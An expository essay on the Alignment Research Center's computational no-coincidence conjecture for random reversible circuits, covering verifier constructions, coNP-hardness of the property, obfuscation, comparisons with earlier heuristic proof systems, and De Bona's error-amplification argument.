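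In a small case, n = 2 and the formula is x₁ AND x₂. Each wire of the last block goes through a Toffoli gate, which flips it if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and then through a NOT gate. A zero in the last block becomes a 1 unless both bits of x are 1, in which case the two flips cancel. The hits are therefore the four inputs 110000, 110100, 111000 and 111100. In general, each x that satisfies the formula gives 2^n hits, one for every value of y, so a formula with a single solution gives exactly as many hits as a random circuit has on average.

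A proof that such a circuit has P would also prove that the formula is unsatisfiable, and for some formulas every such proof may be too long. V can accept the circuit without such a proof because, in a straightforward construction, the gates read the wires of x but never change them, so the rule for idle wires applies. V also accepts the circuits with satisfiable formulas, which the conjecture allows because such circuits almost never occur at random.

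This example shows how the conjecture could be true even if NP and coNP differ. The question about the formula is still just as hard, but V only has to detect that the circuit is of a type in which P could depend on such a question.

### Any shorter description would do

All these structures reduce the information needed to specify a circuit, so V can cover them with a single rule. The advice is a program, which V runs for at most polynomial time. V accepts if the program prints the circuit C and is at least eight bits shorter than the ordinary description of C.

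Soundness follows from counting. Let S be the number of bits in a circuit's ordinary description, about 28 million for n = 100. In ARC's distribution, all 2^S circuits are equally likely. Fewer than 2^(S−7) programs have at most S − 8 bits, and each prints at most one circuit, so fewer than one random circuit in 128 can pass, whatever advice V receives.

Structured circuits pass easily. If no gate changes the first n wires, for example, each gate has far fewer possibilities. For n = 100, this saves at least 5 million bits, far more than the eight V requires.

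If every sufficiently large circuit with P had a program of this kind, the conjecture would be true. Without the time limit, such programs would exist simply because P is rare. Suppose that at most one random circuit in 10^30 has P. If we numbered all the circuits with P, a circuit's number would be about 100 bits shorter than its ordinary description. A short program could print the circuit from its number, but only by going through an enormous number of circuits and testing each one for P, which would exceed the time limit. The open question is whether circuits with P also have structure that V can check quickly.

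### Scrambled circuits

Local rewriting can hide a structure in a circuit by replacing a few gates with others that have the same combined effect. For example, suppose a circuit has a single NOT gate, on wire a. Two identical Toffoli gates, each of which flips wire c if a and b are both 1, can be added before it because they cancel. The NOT gate can then be moved between them if a final gate is added that flips c when b is 1. The resulting four gates on three wires still only flip a.

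In *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing*, Canetti, Chamon and colleagues propose repeating such replacements many times to obfuscate a program, which means hiding how it works while preserving what it does. The first stage replaces small groups of gates with larger equivalent groups. An attacker could easily undo this stage alone by finding groups that have shorter equivalents and shrinking them. The second stage spreads the redundancy through the circuit by replacing larger groups with equivalent groups of the same size. In their main example, a circuit on n wires grows from slightly more than n gates to about n⁴, and then undergoes about n⁵ further replacements, ignoring logarithmic factors.

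The idea comes partly from physics. *Circuit complexity and functionality* (2023) treats circuits with the same gate count and function as states of a physical system. It compares gates mixing between parts of a circuit to gas spreading between containers once they are connected.

If someone scrambles ARC's formula circuit in this way, the advice can list the original circuit and every replacement. V repeats the steps and checks that each new group of gates has the same effect as the group it replaces. This is quick because each group touches so few wires that V can try all their possible values. V accepts if the last step produces C and V recognises the original circuit as one of an acceptable type. The list has about n⁵ steps, so its length is polynomial.

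Whoever scrambled the circuit could write this list down. Somebody who receives only the result may have no practical way to reconstruct it. Canetti and colleagues point out that there is no known feasible way to be sure that a given circuit computes even the identity. This doesn't matter for completeness, which requires only that suitable advice exist. (Whether a stronger form of obfuscation could leave no usable advice at all is a separate objection to the conjecture.)

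Advice cannot always be a list of rewriting steps. Jordan (2013), in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, notes that a finite set of local rules is enough to turn any circuit of Toffoli gates into any equivalent one. But unless NP = coNP, converting between some equivalent circuits takes more than polynomially many steps. Jordan's proof takes a logical formula and builds a circuit that computes the identity exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. If the formula is unsatisfiable, placing this circuit after a layer of 3n NOT gates gives a combined circuit that still flips every bit, so it has P. Rewriting the combined circuit into NOT gates alone would prove the formula unsatisfiable, which could take too many steps. V would instead have to recognise the formula inside the circuit, as it does in ARC's example.

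### What soundness still requires

Soundness is easy to show for some scrambled circuits. If the list starts from a circuit known to have P, such as the one with 3n NOT gates, the advice is a complete proof that C also has P. V then accepts only circuits with P, which are rare.

If the list starts from ARC's formula circuit, C may have hits, but it still returns the first n bits of every input unchanged. V could therefore ignore the list and check this on a single input, as it could for the identity, and a random circuit would pass with probability only 2^−n. Rewriting the circuit, however thoroughly, can't prevent this test from working because it doesn't change the function C computes.

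A better disguise also changes the function, by adding many gates before and after the formula circuit. Each added gate keeps an all-zero last block all-zero and a nonzero one nonzero, such as a Toffoli gate that flips one wire of the last block only if another wire of that block carries a 1. The extended circuit still has P exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, but the added gates can mix all three blocks so thoroughly that test runs no longer reveal anything. Local rewriting can then hide where the added gates end and the formula circuit begins.

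A list of rewriting steps would still let V return a circuit scrambled in this way to a form it can recognise, so completeness is not a problem for these circuits. Soundness would require showing that at most 1 per cent of random circuits can be rewritten into such a form in the number of steps that V allows. The counting argument for short programs doesn't work here, because a list of n⁵ steps is longer than the description of a circuit with n⁴ gates, so there are more possible lists than circuits. A proof would have to show that a typical random circuit has no equivalent circuit in the recognisable form, or at least none reachable in a polynomial number of steps.

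### Checking heuristic arguments instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center describes V as a verifier for heuristic arguments, and the advice as an argument in a formal language that V can process. Christiano and colleagues had earlier compared two kinds of program that evaluate arguments. A proof verifier takes a statement and a proposed proof, and outputs that the statement is true, that it is false, or that the proof is invalid. If the proof is invalid, the verifier gives no verdict on the statement. A heuristic estimator takes a statement and any number of arguments, including none, and always outputs a probability.

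The estimator must be able to change its answer when it receives a new argument. For example, an estimator that treats "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" as independent would predict infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes. It must revise that estimate when someone points out that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. A proof verifier, by contrast, never has to weigh one argument against another, because a valid proof is conclusive.

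For ARC's circuit with idle wires, a good estimator would start with a probability for P of about e^(−2^n). It would raise this to about 1/e given the fact that the first n wires are idle, and lower it to zero if then given a hit. Like an estimator, V can accept an argument that falls well short of a proof. But like a proof verifier, it reads a single string and either accepts or rejects, and it cannot receive the counterargument. Soundness compensates for this by limiting how many random circuits V can accept on one-sided evidence.

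ARC also has a way to measure how good an explanation is, which adds the improbability of the structure cited in the explanation to the improbability that the fact still has given that structure. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* applies this measure to a Boolean circuit that outputs TRUE on all 256 of its inputs. If each output were an independent coin flip, this would be a surprise of 256 bits. Hilton gives the total for the final explanation as 23 bits.

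The same accounting shows why idle wires explain P so well. For n = 100, they reduce the improbability of P from about 1.8 × 10^30 bits to 1.4 bits. The idle wires are themselves improbable, but by at most 28 million bits, the number needed to specify the whole circuit.

No general language for such arguments exists yet. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties an estimator should have, including respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and knew of no estimator with all six. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, writes in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments without a formal language for them, and that creating one would be "a revolutionary achievement". In a 2026 reply, an ARC researcher describes a newer plan to build a family of estimators with different computing budgets. The estimators should be accurate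 without advice when the object is random, and need an explanation only when it is highly structured.

V may not need such a language for every circuit. Hilton suggests that V could begin by comparing the proportions of different types of gates with those in a random circuit. If they differed too much, V could immediately flag the circuit as "possibly structured". (Hilton speaks of rejecting the circuit, but in the terms of the conjecture V would accept it.)

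V could, for example, count affine gates, whose output bits are all parities of input bits, possibly flipped. Of the 40,320 bijections on three bits, 1,344 are affine, or one in 30. A random circuit with a million gates has about 33,300 affine gates on average, with a standard deviation of about 180. If V accepted every circuit whose count is more than 1,100 away from the average, only about one random circuit in a billion would pass. V can accept these circuits without checking anything else because they are so rare, even though an excess of 1,100 affine gates is no reason to think that a circuit has no hits.

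## Why 99 per cent of random circuits and not all of them?

Unless V is allowed some mistakes, it can't accept a circuit just because its gate counts look odd. If V had to be right about every circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, because deciding whether a circuit has P is coNP-hard. The Alignment Research Center proves this in a footnote by translating ordinary circuits into reversible ones.

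### Deciding P is coNP-hard

Let C be an ordinary circuit with n input bits and one output bit. The translated circuit C′ acts on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z:

C′(x, y, z) = (x, y, z) if C(x) = 1

C′(x, y, z) = (x, y, z̄) if C(x) = 0

Here z̄ is z with every bit flipped. Applying C′ twice restores the input, so C′ is a bijection.

As in ARC's example with a built-in formula, an input whose z is all zeros is a hit exactly when C(x) = 1, so C′ has P exactly when C is unsatisfiable.

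ARC reverses this in its footnote, stating that P is true if and only if C is satisfiable. If that were correct, the construction would reduce satisfiability, which is as hard as any problem in NP, to a problem in coNP, and NP = coNP would follow. The corrected version reduces unsatisfiability, which is coNP-hard, to P, so P is also coNP-hard, as ARC concludes.

### Building the circuit from small gates

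The formula for C′ defines a function, but the proof needs a circuit of small reversible gates. Computing C(x) produces intermediate results, which a reversible circuit usually stores on spare wires that start at 0. C′ has no such wires, but it can use the middle block instead, even though y may have any value, as long as every borrowed wire returns to its starting value.

Suppose that C is a formula made of clauses such as (x₁ OR x₂ OR x₃). This clause fails only if all three bits are 0. To flip a target wire t in exactly that case, the circuit borrows a wire u from y and uses four gates:

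1. Flip u if x₁ and x₂ are both 0.
2. Flip t if u is 1 and x₃ is 0.
3. Flip u if x₁ and x₂ are both 0.
4. Flip t if u is 1 and x₃ is 0.

If x₁ and x₂ are both 0, u has opposite values at steps 2 and 4, so t flips exactly once when x₃ is also 0. Otherwise u has the same value at both steps, and any flips of t cancel. Step 3 always restores u. A NOT gate on t then makes t flip when the clause holds, instead of when it fails.

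A similar trick flips t exactly when two conditions, A and B, both hold. The circuit borrows two wires, u and v, and flips u if A holds, v if B holds, u again if A holds, and v again if B holds. Before each of these four steps, it flips t if u and v are both 1. If A and B both hold, the pair (u, v) takes each of its four possible values once, so t flips once. If either condition fails, each value the pair takes occurs an even number of times, so the flips of t cancel.

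While the circuit computes A on wire u, it can borrow v and t, so two wires of the middle block are enough for a formula of any size. Each combination evaluates both conditions twice, so doubling the number of clauses roughly quadruples the number of gates. A formula with 1,024 clauses needs about 6.6 million gates.

The last step extends the flip from t, which is one wire of z, to the rest of z. The circuit flips all the other wires of z if t is 1, once before the computation and once after. These flips cancel unless t has changed in between, so the whole block flips exactly when the formula is true. A final layer of NOT gates reverses this, so that the block flips exactly when the formula is false, as the definition of C′ requires.

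Jordan handles a wire of unknown value in a related way, by running part of a circuit and later its inverse so that unwanted effects cancel. If C is a general circuit instead of a formula, one can first give each gate a variable and add clauses that force the variable to equal the gate's output. This lengthens x, and so increases n, by only the number of gates.

### What a perfect verifier would imply

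Raising 99 per cent to 100 per cent would require V to reject every circuit without P, whatever the advice. Circuits with P are excluded because V has to accept them. If such a V existed, advice that makes it accept a formula's circuit C′ would be a short certificate that the formula is unsatisfiable. Such advice exists if the formula is unsatisfiable, because C′ then has P, but not if it is satisfiable, because C′ then lacks P. Every problem in coNP would therefore be in NP, and the two classes would be equal, because exchanging "yes" and "no" turns each into the other.

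This argument has a gap, because "100 per cent of random circuits" covers only circuits that the distribution can produce, and ARC's example distribution produces only circuits with n² layers. A V that made mistakes on other circuits would still meet the requirement. Adding unused variables to x until n² exceeds the number of gates in C′ closes the gap. Each layer then contains at most one working gate, and gates that do nothing fill the rest. For 1,024 clauses with three variables each, n = 3,100 is always enough. The random distribution can produce any circuit of this form, though with a tiny probability, so V must be correct on it.

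Conversely, if NP equals coNP, every circuit with P has a short certificate that V can check without error, because deciding P is in coNP.

Most complexity theorists expect that NP ≠ coNP, and Hilton says ARC agrees. ARC therefore thinks the 100 per cent version of the conjecture is false, though it believes the 99 per cent version.

### NP and coNP in December 2026

Nobody has proved or disproved that NP = coNP. A proof that they differ would also show that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. If P equalled NP, one could solve every problem in coNP in polynomial time by reversing the answers, so NP and coNP would both equal P. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post of 3 December 2026 on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann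 hypothesis has been proved. He believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine".

If NP = coNP, then ARC's conjecture is true, because P is rare among random circuits. A disproof of the conjecture would therefore also prove that NP ≠ coNP.

In October 2026 OpenAI proved that a related hypothesis is false. The exponential-time hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula whose clauses each have three variables is satisfiable. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0, where n is the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as about

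2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula. The exponent grows more slowly than n, which refutes the hypothesis, but the running time is still far from polynomial. Ignoring the hidden constant and taking logarithms to base 2, the exponent is about two thirds of n when n = 2^100 and 13 per cent of n when n = 2^10,000.

A record of the algorithm's run on an unsatisfiable formula is a certificate that the formula is unsatisfiable. OpenAI's result therefore gives such formulas shorter certificates than a list of all 2^n failed choices, but NP = coNP would require certificates of polynomial length.

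The algorithm doesn't help to decide P for ARC's random circuits either. Translating a circuit into a 3-SAT formula takes roughly one variable for every gate output, or three million for n = 100. Even if the algorithm's exponent were only a hundredth of the number of variables, it would need 2^30,000 steps, while there are only 2^200 relevant inputs to try. Fortnow makes the same point about other problems in NP, such as the travelling salesman problem, where translating to 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new algorithm is no improvement.

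On 24 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The result means that certain polynomials have no efficient circuits made of additions and multiplications. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, quotes the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade, who thinks P versus NP will still need new mathematical methods.

### Most random objects look random

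A reader asked ARC why anyone who rejects NP = coNP should find the conjecture plausible. Hilton answered that 99 per cent of random objects "look random", but not 100 per cent. In his example, one can be confident that a long random string of n bits has between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent zeros and no run of √n alternating bits. For ten million bits, the first prediction fails for fewer than one string in a billion. But every string is equally likely, including the string of all zeros, so no such prediction is true of every string.

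A verifier that must never make a mistake has to determine whether each circuit has P. Under the 99 per cent requirement, V only has to detect some structure that makes the circuit untypical and could be the reason for P. For example, no gate in the circuits C′ changes the wires of x, so V can accept all of them by the rule for idle wires, including those whose formulas are satisfiable. Under the 100 per cent requirement, V would have to distinguish the satisfiable formulas from the unsatisfiable ones, which is the difficulty in NP versus coNP.

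The proof that P is coNP-hard is thus little evidence against ARC's conjecture, because all the hard cases in the proof belong to a tiny, easily recognised family. But Hilton's argument explains only why soundness is easier at 99 per cent. Completeness is as strict as before, so every circuit with P, including any that looks random, must still have advice that makes V accept it.

### Why this number

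The choice of 99 per cent has no deeper justification. Neyman called it "a kind-of lazy way" to avoid specifying how V's error rate depends on n, on the length of the advice and on V's running time. He wanted a bold conjecture that did not claim too much.

He suspects that one could replace 99 per cent with all but an exponentially small fraction of circuits. He also suspects that the conjecture holds for any fixed error rate ε above zero, provided that the advice can be longer or V slower when ε is smaller. He was unsure how much longer or slower, but mentioned that the increase might be exponential in 1/ε. He reasons that when the error rate is lower, V may flag fewer circuits, so it has to check more thoroughly whether a circuit's structure could lead to P.

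Even an exponentially small error rate would be very different from zero. For n = 100, ARC's distribution contains about 2^28,000,000 circuits. If V could be made to accept a 2^−100 fraction of them, that would still be about 2^27,999,900 circuits, and nearly all of them would lack P.

ARC's wording also counts the circuits with P, which V has to accept, toward the error rate, so the error rate can't be lower than the fraction of random circuits that have P. For n = 100, that fraction is at least about 1 in 10^10,668, counting only circuits that have P because of a bit that V can follow from start to finish. No verifier could meet a threshold stricter than that, but 2^−100, or about 10^−30, is far less strict.

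### Earlier ways of weakening NP = coNP

ARC describes its weakening of NP = coNP as natural and, to its knowledge, new. Complexity theorists had already studied several related notions.

An ordinary proof system must provide a proof of every true statement and of no false one. A system with polynomial-length proofs of all logical tautologies exists if and only if NP = coNP, a standard result recalled in *On optimal heuristic randomized semidecision procedures, with application to proof complexity* (Hirsch and Itsykson, 2009). One can weaken these requirements by allowing some true statements to have no short proof, or some false statements to have one.

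Research on random formulas has taken the first course. In a formula with three variables per clause, each clause rules out an eighth of all choices of values. A random formula with n variables and m clauses therefore has 2^n × (7/8)^m satisfying choices on average, which is less than one if m is above about 5.2n. Most formulas with m somewhat above that are unsatisfiable, but proving it for a particular formula may be hard. Researchers already knew that most random formulas have short certificates of unsatisfiability if m is at least of order n^1.5 when *Witnesses for non-satisfiability of dense random 3CNF formulas* (Feige, Kim and Ofek, 2006) lowered this to n^1.4, as *Sparser Random 3SAT Refutation Algorithms and the Interpolation Problem* (2013) recounts. For n = 10,000, and ignoring constants, this reduces the number of clauses needed from a million to about 400,000, while most formulas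 are already unsatisfiable with little more than 52,000.

Such a certificate never exists for a satisfiable formula, so soundness is perfect and only completeness is limited to most random cases. ARC's conjecture instead requires perfect completeness and limits soundness to most random cases. The contrast is especially clear in *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (Li, Ren and Zhong, 2026), which defines a verifier for systems of equations in which each equation fixes the parity of k variables and the right-hand sides are random. The certificate must show that no choice of values satisfies many more than half of the equations. The definition also uses 99 per cent, but as the share of random systems that must have a certificate, and it allows no certificate to prove a false bound.

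Steven Rudich's demi-bits, from 1997, are another example. A generator is an efficient function that stretches a short random string into a longer one. A test breaks the generator if it certifies a noticeable share of all long strings as non-outputs, without ever certifying an actual output. The generator produces demi-bits if every test that breaks it must be exponentially large. Rudich used demi-bits to study why it is hard to prove that particular functions need large circuits. Nobody knows whether demi-bits exist, but Rudich conjectured that a generator based on the subset sum problem is secure in an even stronger sense.

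*Stretching Demi-Bits and Nondeterministic-Secure Pseudorandomness* (Tzameret and Zhang, 2023) explains why the test has to certify randomness. A test that certified the generator's outputs would be trivial, because the seed could be the certificate. If a generator stretches 100 bits to 200, every output has a seed, but a random 200-bit string has one with probability at most 2^-100.

ARC's verifier works in this easier direction, since it must accept every circuit with P and almost no random ones. The task would be trivial if an efficient generator could produce every circuit with P from seeds at least eight bits shorter than the circuits, because the seeds could serve as advice, but nobody has such a generator.

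The usual notion of average-case success would also make the problem trivial. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* defines a heuristic algorithm as one that may give wrong answers on a small fraction of inputs, whether the right answer is yes or no. An algorithm that always said a circuit lacks P would qualify, because P is so rare. ARC avoids this by allowing mistakes only on circuits without P.

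Hirsch and Itsykson had already combined full completeness with soundness for most random cases. In their heuristic proof systems, every true statement must have a proof. A false statement drawn at random from a given distribution must have a less than 1/d chance of having an accepted proof, where d is a number supplied to the verifier. With d = 100, this is essentially ARC's requirement in De Bona's wording, except that Hirsch and Itsykson's verifier may use randomness.

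| Notion | Some certificate must work for | No certificate may work for |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof system | every true statement | any false statement |
| Refutation of random formulas | most random formulas | any satisfiable formula |
| Test that breaks demi-bits | a noticeable share of random strings | any output of the generator |
| Heuristic proof system | every true statement | most random false statements |
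| ARC's verifier | every circuit with P | 99 per cent of random circuits |

The general form of ARC's weakening is therefore at least 15 years older than the conjecture. But Hirsch and Itsykson were asking whether there is a best possible procedure for proving statements if a few errors are allowed, and they showed that there is one whenever one can sample the false statements efficiently. Unlike ARC, they did not propose a coNP-hard problem for which all the proofs would be short. ARC's reason for expecting short advice, that a property as unlikely as P must have an explanation, does not come from their work.

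The definition of a heuristic proof system is also stricter than ARC's in one respect, because the system must work for every d in time polynomial in d. Its error rate can therefore be made as small as one likes with only a moderate increase in running time. ARC requires only a single error rate of 1 per cent, and running V again on the same circuit cannot lower this rate, because V would give the same answer each time. De Bona's *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* lowers it using an extra assumption.

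## Can the 99 per cent be pushed closer to 100?

In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, published on 7 March 2025, De Bona lowers V's error rate by also running V on a second circuit built from the first. He proves that if the conjecture and one extra assumption hold, then for every ε > 0 there is a polynomial-time verifier that accepts every circuit with P when given suitable advice, but can be made to accept at most a fraction ε of the random circuits with hits.

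### One round of amplification

Let W₀ be the set of circuits that have a hit but that V wrongly accepts for at least one choice of advice. In De Bona's wording of the conjecture, W₀ contains at most 1 per cent of the random circuits with hits.

W₀ is in NP. A certificate for a circuit C in W₀ consists of the advice that makes V accept C, together with a hit. Anyone can check it by running V with the advice and then running C on the hit.

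Because deciding P is coNP-hard, deciding whether a circuit has a hit is NP-hard. So there is a polynomial-time algorithm f₀ that translates every circuit C into another reversible circuit, f₀(C), which has a hit exactly when C is in W₀. One way to build f₀(C) is to write a logical formula that is satisfiable exactly when C has a certificate, then put this formula into ARC's construction of a circuit with a built-in formula.

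The new verifier, V₁, reads C and two advice strings. It accepts if V accepts C with the first string and f₀(C) with the second. There are three cases, and "accepts" in the table means that some advice makes the verifier accept:

| Circuit C | f₀(C) | V on C | V on f₀(C) | V₁ on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has P | Has P | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Has a hit and is not in W₀ | Has P | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
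| Is in W₀ | Has a hit | Accepts | Accepts or rejects | Accepts or rejects |

No circuit with P is lost. If C has P, it is not in W₀, since W₀ contains only circuits with hits. So f₀(C) has no hits either, and by completeness V has suitable advice for both C and f₀(C).

If C is in W₀, then f₀(C) has a hit, so V does not have to accept it. V₁ wrongly accepts C exactly when V wrongly accepts both C and f₀(C), that is, when both circuits are in W₀.

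The method depends on every circuit with P having advice that makes V accept it. If V rejects f₀(C) whatever the advice, then f₀(C) has a hit, and so does C. V₁ can therefore reject C without risk of rejecting a circuit with P.

### The extra assumption

So far, nothing guarantees that V₁ is better than V. If f₀ sends every circuit in W₀ to another circuit in W₀, V₁ makes exactly the same mistakes. De Bona rules this out with an assumption he calls Reduction-Regularity ("reduction" is the usual term for a translation between problems).

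It says that there is a fixed number δ between 0 and 1 with the following property. Let L be any problem in NP that contains only circuits with hits, and at most 1 per cent of the random ones. Then there is a polynomial-time translation f such that f(C) has a hit exactly when C is in L, and

Pr[f(C) ∉ L | C ∈ L] ≥ δ for random C.

So f must send at least a fraction δ of L's random members to circuits outside L. When L = W₀, V₁ avoids at least a fraction δ of V's mistakes, so its error rate is at most 0.01 × (1 − δ).

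One can then repeat the step. Let W₁ be the set of circuits that V₁ can wrongly accept. It is also in NP, since two advice strings and a hit make a certificate. Reduction-Regularity provides a translation f₁ for W₁, and V₂ accepts C if V₁ accepts both C and f₁(C). After m rounds, the error rate is at most

0.01 × (1 − δ)^m.

For example, suppose δ = 0.1 and V wrongly accepts 10,000 out of a million random circuits with hits. In the worst case the assumption allows, 9,000 mistakes remain after one round and 8,100 after two. After 43 rounds 108 remain, and after 44 rounds 97, so reducing the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent takes 44 rounds.

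It matters that δ is the same in every round, because if successive rounds removed a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on of the remaining mistakes, the error rate would fall from 1 per cent to 0.75, 0.67 and 0.625 per cent, but never below 0.5 per cent. However, De Bona points out that some rounds may fail completely, as long as infinitely many remove a share δ, although his estimate of the resources required then no longer applies.

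The result also holds under ARC's original wording. If a fraction α of random circuits have P, the amplified verifier rejects at least (1 − α)(1 − ε) of all random circuits, whatever advice it is given.

### What each round costs

Suppose V takes |C|^t steps on a circuit of size |C|, including the time to read the advice, and f₀ takes |C|^γ steps. Then f₀(C) can have size up to |C|^γ, and V may need |C|^(γt) steps to check it. A round therefore multiplies the exponents in the bounds on running time and advice length by γ. If γ is the same in every round, m rounds multiply both exponents by γ^m.

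With γ = 2 and 44 rounds, the factor is 2^44, or about 18 trillion. A verifier that took quadratic time would end up with a bound of |C| to the power of 35 trillion. This is still a polynomial, because the number of rounds depends only on ε and δ and not on the circuit. But by this bound, trying all 2^(2n) relevant inputs would be faster until n reached about 3 × 10^15.

The factor depends heavily on δ and γ. To reduce the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, one needs:

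| δ | Rounds | Factor on the exponents if γ = 1.1 | Factor if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 1.9 | 128 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 66 | 1.8 × 10^13 |
| 0.01 | 459 | 10^19 | 1.5 × 10^138 |

The number of rounds is proportional to log(1/ε), so γ^m grows like a power of 1/ε. Because γ^m appears in the exponents of the running time, the running time grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε. For δ = 0.1 and γ = 2, each further tenfold reduction in the error rate multiplies those exponents by about 3.8 million.

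If all the translations take linear time, γ is 1 and the exponents do not grow. But V₁ runs V twice, V₂ runs V₁ twice, and so on, so 44 rounds still require about 18 trillion runs of V. The number of runs grows like a power of 1/ε, which is far slower than exponential growth.

De Bona acknowledges that a fixed γ may be too optimistic. With the standard translation, γ does grow. The formula for f₀(C) has to describe V's whole computation, so if V takes |C|^t steps, f₀(C) has size at least about |C|^t, and V₁ needs about |C|^(t²) steps. Each round squares the exponent. Starting from 2, it reaches 65,536 after four rounds and 2^(2^44) after 44.

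### Do translated circuits look random?

If f₀(C) behaved like a random circuit with a hit, V would reject it with probability 99 per cent, so δ would be 0.99 and a single round would achieve an error rate of 0.01 per cent. De Bona requires only some fixed δ above zero. But f₀(C) comes from a very particular construction, and V may be able to distinguish it from a random circuit with a hit.

This is a serious problem if the translation ends with ARC's construction. A verifier that uses the rule for idle wires accepts every circuit with a built-in formula, so it accepts f₀(C) for every C in W₀, and the round removes no mistakes.

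De Bona himself raises the general objection that f₀ might conceivably always produce circuits with structure that V accepts, since every circuit in W₀ has such structure. He replies that translating in two steps, first from W₀ to logical formulas and then from formulas to circuits, would probably remove the structure. He considers the assumption "quite reasonable" and suggests that experiments might support it, though he thinks it may depend on the distribution over circuits.

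The first step may well remove whatever made C look unusual, but the second step adds a structure of its own, and V only needs to recognise that structure. Answering the objection would require a different second step, whose outputs have no recognisable form.

Scrambling the output does not obviously help either, because the advice can describe how f₀ produced it, whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

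The rule for short programs allows a sharper test of Reduction-Regularity. Let L be the set of circuits that have a hit but pass this rule with a given polynomial time limit. L is in NP and rare enough for the assumption to apply. Take any C in L and any translation f. Running the program for C and then applying f prints f(C), and this combined program is longer only by the fixed number of bits needed to describe f. If f(C) is longer than C by at least that many bits, f(C) also has a short description. It also has a hit, because C does. So f(C) is also in L, unless printing it exceeds the time limit.

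Reduction-Regularity can therefore hold for this L only if either f hardly lengthens many of the circuits or f takes longer than the time limit allows. The standard translations make circuits far longer. If translations lengthen their inputs this much, no single γ works for every L, because the time limit in the definition of L can be any polynomial. This counts against combining Reduction-Regularity with a fixed γ, but it does not refute Reduction-Regularity itself, which allows f to take any polynomial time.

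Research on problems that are hard on average faces the same difficulty. Levin and Venkatesan write in *An Average Case NP-complete Graph Coloring Problem* that typical proofs of NP-completeness rely on special structures, or gadgets, that occur in only "a negligible fraction" of instances. So a problem can be NP-complete even if nearly all its random instances are easy.

Levin and Venkatesan avoided this for one problem, which is to colour the edges of a random directed graph so that only certain patterns appear on any three vertices. Their translation produces graphs that are nearly random, in that no graph is more than polynomially more likely than under the uniform distribution. It marks the vertices it uses with a group of about log n vertices, joined to each other in a particular way. A random graph is likely to contain such a group anyway, and no known algorithm finds one in polynomial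 time.

This shows that a translation can hide its gadgets among features that random instances already have. But the construction was difficult even for a problem chosen for the purpose, and nobody has produced a similar one for reversible circuits and P. It also uses random bits, whereas De Bona's f is deterministic. V could not simply take the random bits from the advice, because someone who wanted V to accept a circuit with hits could choose bits that led V to accept it.

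Even near-random outputs might not be enough. According to the survey *Average-Case Complexity*, a translation between random problems must usually make no output more than polynomially more likely than it is under the target distribution. A set of bad outputs that is rare enough then stays rare. But Reduction-Regularity concerns only random circuits already in W₀, which are at most 1 per cent of the total. A translation could meet the usual condition and still send each of them to another circuit in W₀, because W₀ is as common among the inputs as among the outputs.

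*Average-Case Complexity* describes another way to relate error rates, a result by Ryan O'Donnell that covers rates from one over a polynomial up to nearly one half. If some problem in NP is hard to solve with an error rate at the low end of this range, then some problem in NP is hard to solve even with an error rate near the high end. The second problem may differ from the first, but ARC's conjecture provides a verifier only for P. Any amplification therefore has to lead back to P, which is why De Bona needs an assumption about translations into P.

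### Only finitely many circuits of each size

De Bona also considered a stronger assumption, under which the original V, and not just the latest verifier, rejects at least a share δ of the translated circuits in each round. The verifier after m rounds then runs V only on C and on m translated circuits, instead of doubling the number of runs each round. If every translation takes at most |C|^γ steps for the same γ, the running time grows in proportion to m, and therefore to log(1/ε).

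Neyman replied that this would be too strong, because it would imply NP = coNP. If circuits of a given size can be described in S bits, there are at most 2^S of them. ARC's example distribution makes them all equally likely, so wrongly accepting even one gives an error rate of at least 2^(−S). An error rate below 2^(−S) therefore means that V makes no mistakes on these circuits.

For n = 100, S is about 28 million. With δ = 0.1, the error rate falls below 2^(−S) after about 184 million rounds, or 6.6 rounds for every bit. That is a large number, but it is proportional to the length of the circuit's description, so the whole procedure would still take polynomial time. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, since the converse is already known. (The number of translations now grows with the circuit, so this also requires a single algorithm that can produce them all.)

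Neyman had not formed a view on Reduction-Regularity, but he thought it unlikely that there is a fairly easy proof that the conjecture is equivalent to NP = coNP. De Bona answered that the conclusion also depends on the fixed γ, which he again called "quite optimistic". If the running time of the translations grows doubly exponentially with the number of rounds, the total running time can be exponential in 1/ε even under the stronger assumption.

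De Bona's main argument avoids this problem. The set of mistakes shrinks to nothing as the number of rounds goes to infinity, but this does not show that P is in NP. Each additional round can raise the exponent of the running time, so the limit need not be a polynomial-time verifier.

### How the cost can depend on ε

Neyman's counting argument applies to any method of reducing errors. Suppose a verifier takes ε as an extra input, and its running time and advice are polynomial in both circuit size and log(1/ε). Setting ε to 2^(−S−1) makes log₂(1/ε) equal to S + 1, so the running time and advice stay polynomial and the verifier makes no mistakes. If NP ≠ coNP, no such verifier exists.

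A running time for V that grows like a power of 1/ε is compatible with NP ≠ coNP. At ε = 2^(−S−1), even a running time proportional to 1/ε would exceed 2^S, and V could check a large random circuit much faster by trying all 2^(2n) relevant inputs. We then learn nothing new from the counting argument. The same is true of a running time exponential in 1/ε, as in De Bona's bound.

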